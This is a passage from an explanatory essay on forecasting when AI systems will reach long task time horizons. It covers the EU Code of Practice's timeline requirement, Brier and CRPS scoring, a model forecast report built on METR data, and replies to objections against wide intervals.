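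The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose AI systems could cause large-scale harm. These companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer that signs the code must put in its safety framework. According to the European Commission, this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced systems.

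For each risk for which a developer has defined risk tiers, Measure 1.1 says the developer must estimate in its framework when it will have an AI system that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing systems has reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies. Developers must justify their estimates, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

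Because the wording is "may", a single date appears acceptable if the developer explains the uncertainty around it. The measure does not require developers to state an interval's coverage, list the curves they considered or score their earlier estimates. But developers must keep a changelog and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of confirming it, so officials could keep the old estimates and score them later. METR (2025) published a sample framework with a section for these timelines.

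Developers must review the framework at least every 12 months after releasing an AI system, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for time horizons. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in 12 months, so an annual review could leave a badly outdated estimate in place.

### Scoring a distribution

Once a forecast includes probabilities, its accuracy can be measured. For a yes-or-no question, the most common measure is the Brier score:

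(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for whether the outcome will be at most z. The CRPS integrates these scores over every threshold z. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

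Suppose two forecasters predict the longest time horizon at the end of 2027, and each gives a 75% chance that it will exceed 100 hours. The first has a median of 160 hours and a 10% chance of exceeding about 390. The second has a median of about 410 hours and a 10% chance of exceeding about 5,800. If the horizon turns out to be 150 hours, both get a Brier score of 0.06 on the 100-hour question. But if their distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their CRPS values are 0.24 and 0.97 doublings, so the second forecast scores about four times worse on CRPS.

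*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested AI systems as forecasters, partly on simulated strategy games in which cities and treasuries grow and sometimes collapse. More capable systems had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy. When the systems gave five percentiles for the same quantities, the more capable ones did worse at the longest forecasting distance, with a correlation of −0.42 under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

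The format of the questions did not cause the reversal. Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the same percentile forecasts for the four quantities most prone to decline. The correlation was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.50 under the CRPS. More capable systems had raised their 90th percentiles to follow the growth, which worsened their CRPS when the growth stopped. The Brier score did not reflect how high those percentiles were because it used a single threshold near the middle of the range.

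Merrill and colleagues then used simulated epidemics to separate the causes. When an epidemic grew exponentially and then declined, more capable systems again scored worse on CRPS. When growth was linear before a similar decline, they scored better. The researchers had picked some of their real-world series because a break had already occurred, but the pattern also appeared in 1,339 unselected measles seasons from US states. These experiments don't test forecasts of AI progress, but they are relevant because capability trends also grow exponentially and may break, which makes it risky to grade a capability forecast on one threshold.

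It makes sense to calculate the CRPS for time horizons in doublings, because in hours the score would depend almost entirely on the longest horizons. If a forecaster predicting a date gives any probability to "never" and the event then happens, the score is infinite. The forecaster can avoid this by fixing a last date for the calculation in advance, or by forecasting the horizon at set dates instead.

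### A model report

The table shows what a complete report could look like for one forecast, dated December 2026. It uses the dates from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, with 95% intervals in brackets. The weights are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | First public AI system with a 50% time horizon of at least 720 hours on self-contained software tasks, without human help |
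| Data | METR's 2026 suite, with systems up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 |
| Straight line, weight 45% | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) |
| Quadratic, weight 22.5% | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) |
| Power law, weight 22.5% | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) |
| Saturating curve, weight 10% | Almost never |
| Reasons for the weights | The fits are equally good, so steady and accelerating growth get equal shares. The 10% for a ceiling is a judgment. |
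| Error shared by all curves | Standard deviation of five months, for a 2.3-fold error in human completion times |
| Pooled quantiles | 10%: July 2027. 25%: December 2027. 50%: June 2028. 75%: start of 2029. 90%: none |
| Chance of no crossing | 10% |
| Past errors | METR's seven-month trend was two doublings too low after a year. The straight line above implies about 21 hours for November 2026, when the best systems reached about 40. |
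| What would change the weights | The longest horizon at the end of 2027: about 170 hours favors the straight line, and 600 or more favors acceleration. A year without a doubling favors the saturating curve. |

The pooled quantiles assume that each curve's dates are normally distributed and leave out the 2% of probability before the date of the report. There is no 90th percentile because slightly more than 10% of the remaining probability is on "never".

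The target needs the most careful definition. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, while a calendar month has about 720 hours, more than four months of full-time work. Moss's dates fit the larger figure better. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a trend that reaches 167 hours in September 2028 would have been at about 40 minutes in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 already had an estimated horizon of about five hours. The two definitions differ by 2.1 doublings, so at that pace a report that says only "one month" could be off by nine months because of wording alone.

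It is also unclear what counts as such a long task. Cotra doubts that time horizons still work for projects of several weeks, because people can split them up and share the pieces. METR noted in January that its suite has no tasks in which a person gives feedback along the way, although most work lasting months involves collaboration. The words "self-contained" and "without human help" remove this ambiguity from the forecast, but they make the target less like a real job. Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons for real work may be far shorter.

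The curves describe the general trend, so the first system may cross the threshold a few months before the trend does. The report also needs a rule in case no task suite can measure 720 hours by then, since METR's measurements were already unreliable above 16 hours in May. One option is to let a named organization decide from the available evidence, and to cancel the forecast if it declines.

A separate calculation, which also relies on METR's measurements, gives a similar date. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a constant doubling time of 3.6 months leads to 720 hours in February 2028, which is between the 25th percentile and the median.

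### Objections to wide intervals

Manski repeats a possibly apocryphal story in which an economist gives President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle. The complaint is that officials have to act and can't decide what to do from a wide interval.

But whether to act often depends on the probability of an early arrival, which can be badly wrong if the interval is too narrow. Suppose that an agency needs 18 months to prepare for AI systems that meet the target above, and that preparing is worthwhile if the chance of their arriving within that time is more than 25%. With the straight line alone, that chance is about 17%, so the agency waits. Adding the five-month shared error leaves the central date unchanged but raises the chance to 29%, which is enough to justify preparing. With the full pool it is 48%, partly because the accelerating curves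 also bring the central date forward.

The objection is fair when an interval is so wide that every option looks equally reasonable. Pimpale and colleagues' range of almost eight years for matching human experts on RE-Bench is nearly that wide. In that case an agency can look for measures that are worthwhile across the whole range, forecast over a shorter period, or pay for better measurements, but narrowing the interval without new evidence would not help.

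The weights are subjective, as critics say, but reporting a single curve is also a choice of weights, with 100% on that curve and zero on the rest. Publishing the weights lets readers substitute their own and see what changes. In the model report, keeping 10% on the saturating curve and raising the straight line's weight from 20% to 70% moves the median only from March to September 2028, but lowers the chance of crossing by the end of 2027 from 37% to 16%. The choice of weights therefore matters much more to readers worried about an early arrival than to those who only want a central date.

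More evidence supports the objection that simple trends have often forecast well. This evidence includes Astral Codex Ten's list of predicted plateaus that did not occur and the advantage of simple curves on short, noisy series. Kwa's January note lists the long-run doubling time and its straight-line extrapolation to 2030 among the conclusions that METR's original paper got right.

This record supports giving the simple curve a large weight, as the model report does. It is little evidence of how wide the interval should be, because a method can beat its rivals and still miss by more than it predicted. The pace since January also illustrates how far a good simple trend can miss. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in November 2026 grows to 167 hours, a working month, in about July 2027, at least two and a half years before the date from the long-run trend.
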